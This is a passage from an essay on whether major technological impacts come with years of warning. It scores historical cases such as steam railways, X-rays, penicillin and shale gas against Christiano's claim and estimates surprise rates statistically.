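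Experience also suggested that growth would end. The Dutch had been the richest people in Europe before their economy stagnated. In a passage quoted by the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane, Wrigley says it was reasonable to fear the same fate for England until almost the middle of the nineteenth century. As late as 1848, John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of his generation, still expected a stationary state, though he thought it might be pleasant. According to Wrigley, Karl Marx and his contemporaries were the first to understand that output was rising rapidly and would probably keep rising.

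### Forecasts of steam and railways

People were much better at predicting individual machines. Erasmus Darwin, a physician and Charles Darwin's grandfather, knew Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton. In *The Botanic Garden* (1791) he wrote that steam would soon "Drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car". A steamboat towed two barges along a Scottish canal in 1803, and in 1804 Richard Trevithick's locomotive pulled a load of iron in Wales. Darwin also expected steam to power a flying chariot, but aeroplanes became practical only with the petrol engine.

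The verses were a well-informed guess, since inventors had already built crude steam carriages and boats. Thomas Gray went further in *Observations on a General Iron Rail-way* (1820), proposing a network of steam railways between Britain's main towns. His proposal was "argued" on the foresight scale, because locomotives had been hauling coal near Leeds since 1812. He petitioned ministers for years with almost no success, but by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway.

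Investors also put money into new machines and transport. In 1769 Boulton told Watt that he wanted to make engines for the whole world, because supplying only three counties would not be worth his while. Parliament extended Watt's patent in 1775, which gave the partners 25 years to earn back their money. Canal and railway promoters had to estimate traffic and tolls before they could sell shares, and they sometimes misjudged demand. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, was meant mainly for freight, but in its early years it earned more from passengers.

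Maneschi describes the machines of the period as a visible sign of sweeping economic change, which many people admired and many workers feared. Charles Babbage, who designed the Analytical Engine a few years later, toured factories to write *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). In a passage reprinted by HackerNoon, he warned that new machines often require skills that displaced workers lack, and said it was important for workers to foresee these effects early. Babbage also came close to a theory of sustained growth, arguing that knowledge grows more powerful as it accumulates and suggesting that the tides could supply power if coal ran out.

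### Machines and their joint effect

Someone could have predicted every machine correctly and still missed the rise in incomes. An industry that makes up 2% of national output and becomes 5% more productive each year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to national growth. Sustained growth requires improvements in many industries at once, and then new improvements elsewhere when the old ones run out. Investors in a cotton mill needed to know only whether the mill would be profitable, and they could reasonably expect the economy around it to stay much the same.

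A few people expected the larger change. Condorcet, writing in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the French revolutionary government, predicted that better tools and growing knowledge would let less land and labour support more people. Godwin thought that if everyone shared the work, half an hour of manual labour a day might be enough. Malthus wrote that "many able men" believed the world was close to changes that would decide the fate of mankind. But these hopes owed as much to the French Revolution and the spread of reason as to industry, and neither Condorcet nor Godwin recognised that coal could overcome the limits of land.

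The best forecast came from Thomas Macaulay, a historian and politician, in an essay of January 1830. He imagined that in 1930 Britain and Ireland would have fifty million people, "better fed, clad, and lodged" than the English of his day, and that every house would contain machines not yet invented in 1830. He said that many people would think him insane if he predicted this, and insisted that he was not prophesying. The two islands had about 49 million people in 1931 and were much richer than in 1830.

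Macaulay reached this picture by extending past trends, asking why people who saw nothing but improvement behind them should expect only decline ahead. Ricardo had a much better theory of how an economy works, but it led him to the wrong conclusion because coal and invention kept removing the limit he had assumed. Macaulay's method is not reliable in general, since a Dutch writer using it just before the Dutch economy stagnated would have predicted continued growth.

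### Slow change and few forecasters

The slow pace of the Industrial Revolution is a strong defence of Christiano's claim that big impacts come with a few years of warning. Steam engines were widely known by 1830, and governments had decades to respond to problems as they appeared, as Parliament did when it limited children's factory work in 1833. The slow pace does not support the stronger claim that people planned for the effects years ahead, because it also helped to hide what was happening. And the change was not slow for handloom weavers, whose earnings fell by more than half within about thirty years as power looms spread.

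Another defence is that hardly anyone made forecasts in the eighteenth century. Without national accounts or even a census, an economist had no growth rate to project. The lack of a good forecast in 1776 is weak evidence that one would be impossible now, so this case should count for less than one in which modern experts were surprised. But some capable people did think about the long run, and their main error was about what could happen, which better statistics alone would not have corrected. A statistician with complete records of every earlier economy would have found that growth had always petered out, and would probably have agreed with Ricardo.

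The only earlier change that Wrigley considers comparable to the Industrial Revolution is the beginning of farming more than 10,000 years ago. Farming spread over thousands of years and began long before writing, so nobody can know what the first farmers expected. It is also one of the growth transitions that the economist Robin Hanson uses to forecast AI in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

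### Scoring the case

The table separates railways, as an example of a particular technology, from the general rise in incomes. The dates of major impact are rough.

| | Steam railways | Sustained growth of incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best early forecast | Gray, 1820 | Macaulay, 1830 |
| First serious plan | 1803 (an ironmaster backs Trevithick) | None |
| First working version | 1804 | No single device |
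| Major impact | About 1850 | About 1850 |
| Warning interval | 47 years | None |
| Rollout interval | 46 years | Does not apply |

Railways, steam engines and cotton mills easily pass Christiano's test. The rise in incomes passes if judged by what informed people would have found plausible in 1847, when growth was already under way and Macaulay's essay was seventeen years old, but not if judged by what they expected of the coming century in 1776 or 1817. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo would all have found it very hard to believe that Britain's average income today is more than ten times what it was in their time.

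The evidence clearly supports the narrower claim about first versions. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the heat in its coal into useful work, so it made sense mainly for pumping water out of coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Steam power added very little to national productivity until after 1830.

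## X-rays, penicillin and shale gas

It is easier to check whether people foresaw X-rays, penicillin and shale gas than whether they foresaw the Industrial Revolution, because the dates of all three are well recorded. Nobody can say in which year the Industrial Revolution took people by surprise.

The three cases surprised people in different ways. A discovery is unforeseen if informed people did not know the thing was possible, as with fission in 1938. An impact is unforeseen if people knew about the technology but did not expect it to matter so much or so soon. Christiano's claim is about impacts, so an accidental laboratory discovery counts against the claim only if it has a large effect before informed people have had a few years to anticipate that effect.

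### Röntgen's accident

On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist at Würzburg in Germany, was passing electricity through a glass tube that contained almost no air. According to *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, an article about an Irish negligence trial, he noticed a green glow on a nearby piece of fluorescent-coated cardboard. He had covered the tube, so ordinary light could not have caused the glow.

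A high voltage in such a tube drives electrons away from the negative terminal. When they hit the glass or a piece of metal and stop suddenly, some of their energy becomes X-rays. The rays pass easily through flesh, but bone and metal absorb many of them and cast a shadow on a photographic plate.

William Crookes, who later warned of a wheat shortage, had developed tubes of this kind in the 1870s, so physicists had probably been making X-rays for about twenty years without knowing it. In 1890 two men in Philadelphia accidentally took an X-ray picture of some coins, but they understood what it was only after Röntgen's announcement.

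Röntgen published a short paper in late December. Zonneveld (2020), in *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz*, writes that Röntgen posted prints to about half a dozen scientists on 1 January 1896. A Vienna newspaper reported the discovery on 5 January, and London and New York newspapers followed within two days. John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, X-rayed a needle in a colleague's hand on 11 January, about nine weeks after the discovery and two weeks after the paper.

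Doctors and physicists could move so quickly because they already had the equipment and the instructions were short. Cattell, in *Roentgen's Discovery*, told American doctors in 1896 that taking an X-ray picture required only an induction coil, a Crookes tube and an ordinary photographic plate. *Rectification*, an article about a forged early X-ray picture, notes that Röntgen used 84 words to describe how to produce the rays, and that the New York *Sun* cut this to 44. American physicists did not have to wait for a translation of his paper. On 22 January an American trade journal published an editorial doubting the whole story, and five days later a physicist at Yale took an X-ray picture.

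Herbert Jackson was already using a "focus tube" in London before Röntgen discovered X-rays, according to *The Book World of Medicine and Science*. The tube's curved negative terminal concentrated the electrons on a small target, an important improvement because it made X-ray pictures sharper.

X-rays spread faster without preparation than any other technology in these cases. Nobody had built factories or trained doctors for them in advance. The atomic bomb's three-week rollout, by comparison, followed years of preparation.

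### X-rays at war

People saw uses for X-rays almost as soon as they learned of them. In March 1896 a journal article, *Roentgen's Discovery*, described using them to find bullets and swallowed objects, and to tell fractures from dislocations. *Medical Imaging* counts 1,044 scientific articles on X-rays in the first year.

Armies were nearly as quick to use X-rays. *Walter Calverley Beevor, the Tirah Campaign and the Origins of Military Radiology* (Thomas, 2023) dates the first recorded use on war wounds to May 1896, when a hospital in Naples examined Italian soldiers back from Abyssinia. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Military radiology*, the hospital examined two soldiers, both with broken forearms. That same month, an editor who had shown X-ray pictures at a British military hospital wrote that future expeditions would probably carry the equipment. Both sides used X-rays in the 1897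 war between Greece and Turkey.

Walter Beevor, a British army surgeon, took his own X-ray set to the North-West Frontier of India that autumn. He tried mules and camels, but found it safest to have two men carry the boxes slung between poles. He examined 200 patients. Doctors suspected one of them, a cavalryman with a stiff elbow, of faking his injury to get a pension. Beevor put the arm in front of a fluorescent screen and saw a bullet by the joint. By 1900 the army had a standard set and had sent seventeen sets to South Africa, according to *The Röntgen Society* (1900).

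This helped wounded soldiers, but it did not change how armies fought. The field hospitals in Beevor's campaign received about 900 casualties from a force of 38,000. In civilian hospitals, X-rays improved the treatment of fractures, but the effect was too small to show up in national output. By 1900 some doctors were disappointed, and the president of the Röntgen Society suggested that people might have expected too much at first.

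X-rays don't refute Christiano's claim, because their impact clearly wasn't major by the end of 1898, three years after Röntgen's paper. Army doctors used X-rays on a very large scale in the First World War, but by then the technology was almost twenty years old. A more consequential discovery that needed only existing equipment could have refuted the claim.

### A search that was already under way

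In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and was killing the bacteria around it. The mould made penicillin, which stops many bacteria from building their cell walls properly, so they burst. Human cells don't have these walls. Fleming published his finding in 1929, but penicillin was unstable and hard to purify, and he mainly used it to separate kinds of bacteria in the laboratory.

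The discovery was an accident, but other scientists had been looking for drugs against bacteria for decades. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich knew that dyes stain some cells and leave others alone, and reasoned that a chemical might poison a microbe while sparing the patient. His team tested hundreds of arsenic compounds and found Salvarsan, which went on sale as a treatment for syphilis in 1910. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk, who tested dyes on infected mice for a German chemical company, found the first sulfonamide drug. By the end of the decade, doctors were using sulfonamides against pneumonia and infections after childbirth.

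In 1939 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford began a planned study of substances that microbes produce against each other, including Fleming's penicillin. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four. The treated mice survived the night and the others died. On 12 February 1941 a 43-year-old policeman, Albert Alexander, became the first patient to receive the Oxford team's penicillin. He improved for several days, but the supply ran out and he died.

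The Oxford team grew the mould on the surface of liquid in shallow trays, so a large output would have required a huge number of trays. American government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, fed it on corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making starch, and they and drug companies learned to grow it throughout the liquid in large, stirred tanks. In March 1942 a single patient used half the American supply of penicillin, and by June there was enough for ten, according to the notes to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020). Two years later the United States had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy.

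American penicillin output rose about eightyfold in one year, from roughly 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.7 trillion in 1944. An early course of treatment for syphilis took 1.2 million units, so the 1943 output could have treated about 17,500 patients and the 1944 output about 1.4 million. Planners were not certain that growing the mould was the best method, and a large wartime programme tried to make penicillin from simple chemicals instead, but found no practical way to do it.

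### Penicillin and syphilis deaths

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, points out that penicillin could have been a jump by being far more effective than earlier drugs, by being far cheaper, or by abruptly reducing disease. AI Impacts looked for a jump in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 and found none equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The largest equalled five years of progress and came in about 1940, before doctors had any useful supply of penicillin. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the sharpest change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress.

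AI Impacts found the early fall in deaths puzzling and could suggest only one other cause, a national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938. Its evidence on cases is also limited, because the figures start in 1941 and give only three years of data for estimating the earlier trend.

Penicillin's main advantage over the older drugs was that patients could tolerate the treatment. A course of arsenic and bismuth lasted about a year and had serious side effects. Doctors reported curing more than 90% of the patients who finished it, but perhaps only a quarter did, so about 23 of every 100 who started recovered. Penicillin took about eight days. Nearly all patients could finish the course, and early reports gave success rates of 80 to 85%. The studies may have defined success differently, but on these figures penicillin cured three to four times as many of the people who began treatment.

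Deaths from syphilis are a poor measure of how suddenly penicillin took effect. The disease often kills ten or more years after infection, so a drug that cured new patients in 1944 would not have prevented many deaths until the 1950s. There was also already a treatment that worked for patients who could endure it. Penicillin had a faster effect on infected wounds and blood poisoning, which can kill within days, but the study did not measure these.

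American deaths from all infectious diseases were already falling fast before penicillin came into wide use. They fell by about 3% a year between 1900 and 1937, then by about 8% a year until 1952. The decline sped up when sulfonamides came into use. Penicillin, a much better drug for many infections, became widely available several years later.

### Gas from shale

Shale is a fine-grained rock that can hold natural gas in tiny pores. The pores barely connect, so an ordinary well collects only the gas closest to it. In hydraulic fracturing, a crew pumps water, sand and small amounts of chemicals into the well at high pressure. The pressure cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that gas can flow out.

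Horizontal drilling exposes more of the rock than vertical drilling does. A vertical well through a layer of shale 100 metres thick touches 100 metres of it. If the drill turns sideways and runs along the layer for 1,500 metres, the well touches fifteen times as much, and the crew can fracture the rock at many points.

The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range energy projections and later compares them with what happened. The table uses figures from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), in trillions of cubic feet.

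| Year of projection | US gas output in 2015 | Net gas imports in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 26.2 | 5.5 |
| 2005 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| 2008 | 19.5 | 4.0 |
| 2010 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| Actual | 27.1 | 0.9 |

In 2005 EIA projected total American gas use in 2015 to within 2%, but it greatly underestimated how much of that gas would be produced domestically. At the growth rate it projected, American output would not have reached its actual 2015 level until about 2050. The United States became a net exporter of gas in 2017, a year for which EIA had projected net imports of 7.3 trillion cubic feet.

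EIA's 2001 projection of gas output looks very accurate, but this was largely luck. EIA expected Americans to use 15% more gas in 2015 than they did, and assumed producers would meet much of this extra demand. Output then fell until 2005, and EIA lowered its projections. In 2010, after output had risen for four years in a row, it was still projecting almost no growth.

EIA stresses that these projections are not predictions, because they assume that laws stay the same and most trends continue. It also publishes more optimistic cases, but according to its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), gas output in some years exceeded even the one that assumed plentiful resources and faster technical progress. EIA attributes this to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and companies recovering more of the gas in the rock.

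In 2016, EIA projected total gas output of 31.1 trillion cubic feet for 2021. Actual output was 34.1 trillion, most of it from shale. Some critics had thought EIA was too optimistic. Resilience's *2016 Shale Gas Reality Check* (2016) describes the work of David Hughes, an earth scientist who had found EIA's shale projections "consistently and greatly overstated".

### Thirty years of preparation

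The techniques behind the boom were old. Oil companies had used hydraulic fracturing since the late 1940s and horizontal drilling on a commercial scale since the 1980s. In 1976 the federal government began a research programme on shale in the eastern states. Its scientists collected rock samples, mapped natural cracks and tested ways of making new ones, and in 1986 the programme helped pay for a horizontal shale well in West Virginia. From 1980 companies also received a tax credit for producing gas from rock that made it hard to extract.

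Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth in 1981. For years its engineers fractured the rock with thick, expensive gels, and the wells were barely profitable. In the late 1990s they tried a fluid that was almost entirely water, which cost much less and worked better. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 for about $3 billion and combined the new fluid with horizontal drilling. Shale's share of American natural gas production rose from about 2% in 2000 to roughly half in 2015.

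So some companies were investing heavily in shale while others prepared for a shortage. In 2003 Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, urged the country to import more liquefied gas by ship, and several firms built terminals to receive it. Cheniere Energy opened one in Louisiana in 2008 and began exporting gas from the same site in 2016. Its investors had their own money at stake and were still as wrong as EIA.

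The national economic effect was measurable but modest. Power companies paid about $3.30 per million British thermal units of gas in 2015, whereas EIA's 2005 projection implied about $6.20. If the same gap had applied to every buyer, the year's gas would have cost roughly $80 billion more at the projected price, or a little under half a per cent of national output. That figure is a rough upper estimate of the benefit, because shale was not the only reason for low prices and gas producers lost income from part of what buyers saved.

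### Surprise without a refutation

The dates for X-rays and shale gas depend most on judgement. The X-ray date is the earliest at which one could reasonably call the technology's impact major, and the shale gas date is the year when its effect on national supply was becoming clear.

| | X-rays | Penicillin | Shale gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1896 | 1939 | 1976 |
| First working version | 1895 | 1941 | 1981 |
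| Major impact | About 1915 | 1944 | About 2010 |
| Warning interval | 19 years | 5 years | 34 years |
| Rollout interval | 20 years | 3 years | 29 years |

X-rays surprised everyone, including Röntgen. Nobody had forecast the discovery, so the surprise can't be measured in years. It shows that useful inventions can arrive without warning. Christiano did not claim otherwise, and the example does not refute either the strong or the weaker form of his claim about big impacts.

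Penicillin barely passes his test. In 1941, three years before the drug mattered in the war, a doctor could have read the Oxford team's results in a medical journal and had already seen what sulfonamides could do. In 1938, few doctors would have thought of Fleming's mould, though many expected better drugs of some kind. The strong claim that people planned for the impact years ahead also holds, by a margin of five years. Penicillin's strategic effects came about sixteen years after Fleming's discovery but only three years after the first Oxford patient, whereas the Hoover Institution puts the delay at a decade.

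Shale gas is the clearest case here of an unforeseen impact. Companies and federal researchers had been planning for decades, and in 2007 an engineer who knew the Barnett Shale would have found a large rise in output plausible, so the case passes Christiano's test. But it is a counterexample to the stronger claim that governments and investors will also see the impact coming. EIA's projections for 2015 were still far too low five years ahead, even though it had good data and a detailed model, and the technology was already in commercial use.

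## How the cases compare

The table ranks fifteen cases from the longest warning interval to the shortest. Where a technology had more than one major impact, the table uses the earliest, which is the least favorable to Christiano's claim. This choice matters most for the tank and synthetic nitrogen, which would both rank much higher if measured by their later impacts.

| Case | Highest grade | Who had the warning | Warning interval (years) | Rollout interval (years) | What people missed |
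| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | Dated (chips only) | Engineers, firms, governments | 55 | 50 | Use |
| Steam railways | Planned | Engineers, investors | 47 | 46 | Use |
| Electric power | Planned | Engineers, investors, the public | 45 | 40 | Date |
| Nuclear power | Planned | Everyone | 39 | 34 | Size |
| Shale gas | Planned | Some drillers and federal researchers | 34 | 29 | Size |
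| Internet | Planned | Computer researchers | 30 | 30 | Use |
| X-rays | Planned | Everyone, once Röntgen had published | 19 | 20 | Existence |
| Aeroplane | Planned | Engineers, armies | 16 | 11 | Date, size |
| Intercontinental missile | Dated | Specialists, governments | 14 | 3 | Date |
| Synthetic nitrogen | Planned | Chemists | 8 | 7 | Use |
| Atomic bomb | Dated | Allied insiders | 6 | 3 weeks | Date |
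| Radar | Planned | British insiders | 5 | 5 | Existence |
| Penicillin | Planned | Medical researchers | 5 | 3 | Existence |
| Tank | Planned | British and French insiders | 3 | 3 | Existence |
| Growth of incomes | Argued | A few writers | None | Does not apply | Size |

Macaulay was right about the date and size of the growth in incomes, but he offered his picture of 1930 as a thought experiment, so its grade in the table is only "argued".

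The median warning interval is 16 years. The five shortest intervals that began with a plan all ended during a world war, and every planned technology that had its major impact in peacetime came with at least 14 years' warning. People mostly misjudged a technology's uses or importance when the warning was long, but when it was short, outsiders often did not know the technology existed.

### What goes with long warning

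A theory that predicts performance gives early warning because engineers can use it to work out what a machine needs before anyone builds it, as the rocket equation allowed for missiles. By the 1950s, forecasters could also have used measured trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft. Anyone watching both trends could have predicted that the time a weapon took to cross the Atlantic would drop suddenly once rockets had the range.

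A theory can also mislead people, as one did with superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that was superconducting at around that temperature, and the following year they found a related material that was superconducting at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) equates the second discovery to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. People who knew the theory had more reason to be surprised than people who didn't. Superconductors are not in the table because this jump has not had a major impact.

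Visible demand also makes a technology easier to foresee, because inventors can explain to investors their goal and why it would pay. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led five attempts in nine years to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and had to keep raising money from a doubtful public. According to Grace, a cable laid in 1858 worked for about a month, though one 98-word message took 16 hours. A lasting cable followed in 1866. AI Impacts estimates that each of these cables represented more than 1,000 years of progress in the speed of short messages, yet Field had been publicly asking for money to build them. Penicillin came with much less warning, even though the demand was just as obvious. Doctors had always wanted a safe cure for infections, but that didn't help them identify which mould to study.

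In the comments on *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, Christiano expected warning mainly because development would be costly and involve many parties. Railways and electric power fit his argument well, since their promoters had to seek capital and customers in public. The Manhattan Project was just as costly but gave outsiders almost no warning. A large workforce makes a project visible only if the workers know what they are building and can talk about it.

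### What goes with short warning

An unknown physical effect can leave experts with nothing to forecast from, as fission did before 1939. Grace suggests three other features of nuclear weapons that may help explain their jump: they received enormous investment, they needed a critical mass, and by the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already well worth trying to develop one on a huge scale. People think of most inventions while they are still too difficult or expensive to develop, which leaves time to discuss them.

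Newly discovered effects seldom lead to anything so abrupt. After a quick look at a list of scientific advances, Grace guesses that about 70 in the twentieth century were roughly as important as high-temperature superconductors, and that probably far fewer immediately gave people a new capability. X-rays did immediately give people a new capability, but it took nearly twenty years to have a large impact.

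Secrecy leaves insiders knowing more than everyone else, as it did with radar, but it works poorly when the underlying theory is public. Both superpowers hid the details of their missile programmes, yet specialists everywhere could already calculate what a long-range rocket would need.

Rollout can be very quick if the necessary equipment is already in place. Grace estimates that operators were sending telegrams within a day of the cable ship reaching port in 1866. Hospitals and laboratories also had the equipment they needed, and they took X-ray pictures within weeks. Shale drillers already had their main techniques too, but they took about two decades to affect national supply.

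The growth of incomes is the best example of many small improvements whose combined effect hardly anyone estimated. Computer chips also improved through many small steps, but Moore could extend an existing trend, while economists in 1800 had no such trend for the whole economy.

These conditions suggest useful questions about a new technology, but they don't work as rules. Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of secrecy, war and new physics, especially since the atomic bomb combined all three.

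### How much can fifteen cases show?

Suppose that each important technology has the same chance, p, of taking people by surprise, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no surprises in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A standard upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten cases this gives 26%, so even ten technologies that all came with ample warning would be compatible with a surprise rate of about one in four.

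Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of an upper bound. After s surprises in n cases, it puts the chance that the next case will be a surprise at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no surprises in ten cases, that chance is 1/12, or about 8%.

The number of surprises in the table depends on the standard. Every case passes a lenient one, Christiano's test with insiders counted among the informed people. Penicillin and the tank pass narrowly, and the growth of incomes passes only because of the late date chosen for its impact.

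A strict standard asks whether the outsiders with most reason to prepare expected the impact three years ahead. Six cases fail:

- the tank and synthetic nitrogen for explosives, because the German army expected neither
- radar and the atomic bomb, because few people outside the secret programmes had reason to expect them
- the growth of incomes, because leading economists still expected it to stop
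- shale gas, because official forecasters and investors in import terminals expected a shortage

If some surprises have occurred, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer would be 5%.

| Record | Surprises | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten cases, for illustration | 0 | 26% | 8% |
| Fifteen cases, lenient standard | 0 | 18% | 6% |
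| The same, but counting the growth of incomes as a surprise | 1 | 28% | 12% |
| Fifteen cases, strict standard | 6 | 64% | 41% |

Two people who agree on every date in the main table could still get a surprise rate of 6% or 41% from Laplace's estimate, depending on which standard they use.

Even the figures for a clean record depend on prior assumptions. Before any cases are counted, Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It therefore starts with even odds that most important technologies are surprises, which is a strange assumption for anyone who knows some history. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other starting assumptions, also meant to be neutral, give very different answers when an event has never occurred. With ten cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8%,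 depending on the assumption.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using real background knowledge instead. In their example, a new dye for medical scans has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. A common approximation, three divided by the number of cases, puts the upper bound on the rate of serious reactions at 1.8%. But doctors know the old dye causes such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If they start from that figure, with reasonable uncertainty about how the new dye compares, the bound falls to 0.11%.

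Suppose someone starts out believing that about one important technology in twenty comes as a surprise, and gives this belief as much weight as twenty observed cases. Adding the fifteen actual cases lowers the estimate to 1/35, or about 3%, under the lenient count and raises it to 7/35, or 20%, under the strict count. The starting belief has a large effect on both estimates because it carries more weight than the fifteen cases.

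The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate, even for someone who wants to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme that had correctly given about 13,000 negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the upper bound for the false positive rate, and 5.3% with the researchers' best estimate of that rate, so the supposedly cautious figure made the illness look less likely. Similarly, 26% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with ten clean cases, and it would be a mistake to use it as the probability that the next technology will be a surprise.

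### Fame, shared causes and hindsight

A more serious problem is that these fifteen cases are not a random sample. Some are in the table because they are famous, and an invention may be famous partly because it surprised people. X-rays, penicillin, shale gas and the growth of incomes are there because they seemed likely to have been surprises. This selection probably raises the surprise rate. But historians may have overlooked inventions that had large effects without drawing much attention, and leaving those out could lower the rate.

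AI Impacts had the same difficulty when it measured jumps in technological trends. It chose 38 trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, found one of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them, and describes its results as at most a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. It judges that 12 of the 50 had a big jump.

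This is a better sample, but the author made the judgements quickly, mostly after reading an encyclopedia article about each technology. A commenter compared the list with more detailed work by AI Impacts, which covered eight of the same technologies. The author had marked seven of the eight as plausibly having a big jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. A jump can also be foreseen, so these counts don't show how many of the technologies came as a surprise.

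The cases are not independent either. Seven of the fifteen had their major impact during a world war, when governments paid for speed and kept secrets. Four of those seven are surprises under the strict standard, compared with two of the other eight. Some cases also led to others, since the internet needed computers and computers needed electric power. If the fifteen cases carry only as much information as seven independent ones, the upper bound on the rate of an outcome seen in none of them rises from 18% to 35%.

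Hindsight affects the grades, because a lucky guess can look like foresight. If 200 writers each make a wild guess about the future, and each guess has a 2% chance of coming true, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be right. Most of the wrong guesses will be forgotten. Budgets are better evidence of foresight than quotations, but people also fund projects that fail, so a list of successful technologies will make planning look more reliable than it is.

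In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that researchers can make any development look continuous if they search enough archives and measure enough variables. He thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. For example, even if shipbuilding progressed smoothly in Europe, that would not have helped the Aztecs. The author replied that he had not smoothed out any discontinuities, and had counted radar as a big one even though it went through many versions during the war.

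Someone had already predicted or planned each of the six technologies that count as surprises under the strict standard, but the people who most needed the warning either did not have it or did not believe it. Hindsight also makes it difficult to judge what those people would have found plausible. For example, anyone who now tries to imagine what an informed person thought about bombers in 1937 already knows how the air battles of 1940 ended.

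In a fairer test, the researcher would choose sources before looking for forecasts. For instance, they could read every issue of a trade journal from three years before each impact and record all the predictions, including those that failed.

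## What larger collections of forecasts and trends show

The fifteen cases are technologies that we already know mattered, checked in hindsight for earlier predictions. Governments and investors start with a prediction instead and must decide whether to believe it. Even if people had predicted every important technology in history, most of their predictions could still have been wrong.

Suppose experts consider 1,000 possible technologies and confidently predict that 180 of them will have a major impact within thirty years.

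| | Major impact | No major impact | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Not predicted | 2 | 818 | 820 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The experts predicted 18 of the 20 technologies that mattered, so 90% of important technologies came with warning. But only 10% of their 180 predictions were right. The other 162 were false alarms, technologies that people confidently predicted but that did not arrive, or did not matter, in the stated time. The predictions were still useful, because a predicted technology was about 40 times as likely to matter as one that nobody had predicted. Christiano's claim is about the share of important technologies that were predicted, so it can be true no matter how few predictions are right.

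Even technologies that receive serious funding can be false alarms. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft and never flew one on nuclear power. Britain and France developed Concorde, a supersonic airliner, expecting to sell well over a hundred, but only fourteen entered airline service. Both technologies reached "planned" on the foresight scale.

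### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and the panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

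*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts separately rated each forecast from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

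The forecast about nuclear explosives was a serious one. In December 1967 the US government set off a nuclear device deep under New Mexico to release natural gas from the rock. The blast released gas, but it was too radioactive to sell, and the government gave up on such projects in the 1970s. Hydraulic fracturing, which later released gas from rock on a huge scale, was by then already a routine oilfield technique.

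The panel's scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was, and the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. He already knew the panel's result, so his agreement is only modest support for it.

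Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a chance above 83%. He acknowledges that they also denied trying to predict the future. If "very likely" meant only 65 to 90%, they would still have been overconfident.

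The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright attributes this success to steady trends that forecasters could extend, since these technologies were already becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967. Moore's forecast for chips succeeded for the same reason. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 100 forecasts covered nine fields, an average of about eleven per field.

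### Getting the year right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether events happened close to the predicted year. It allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

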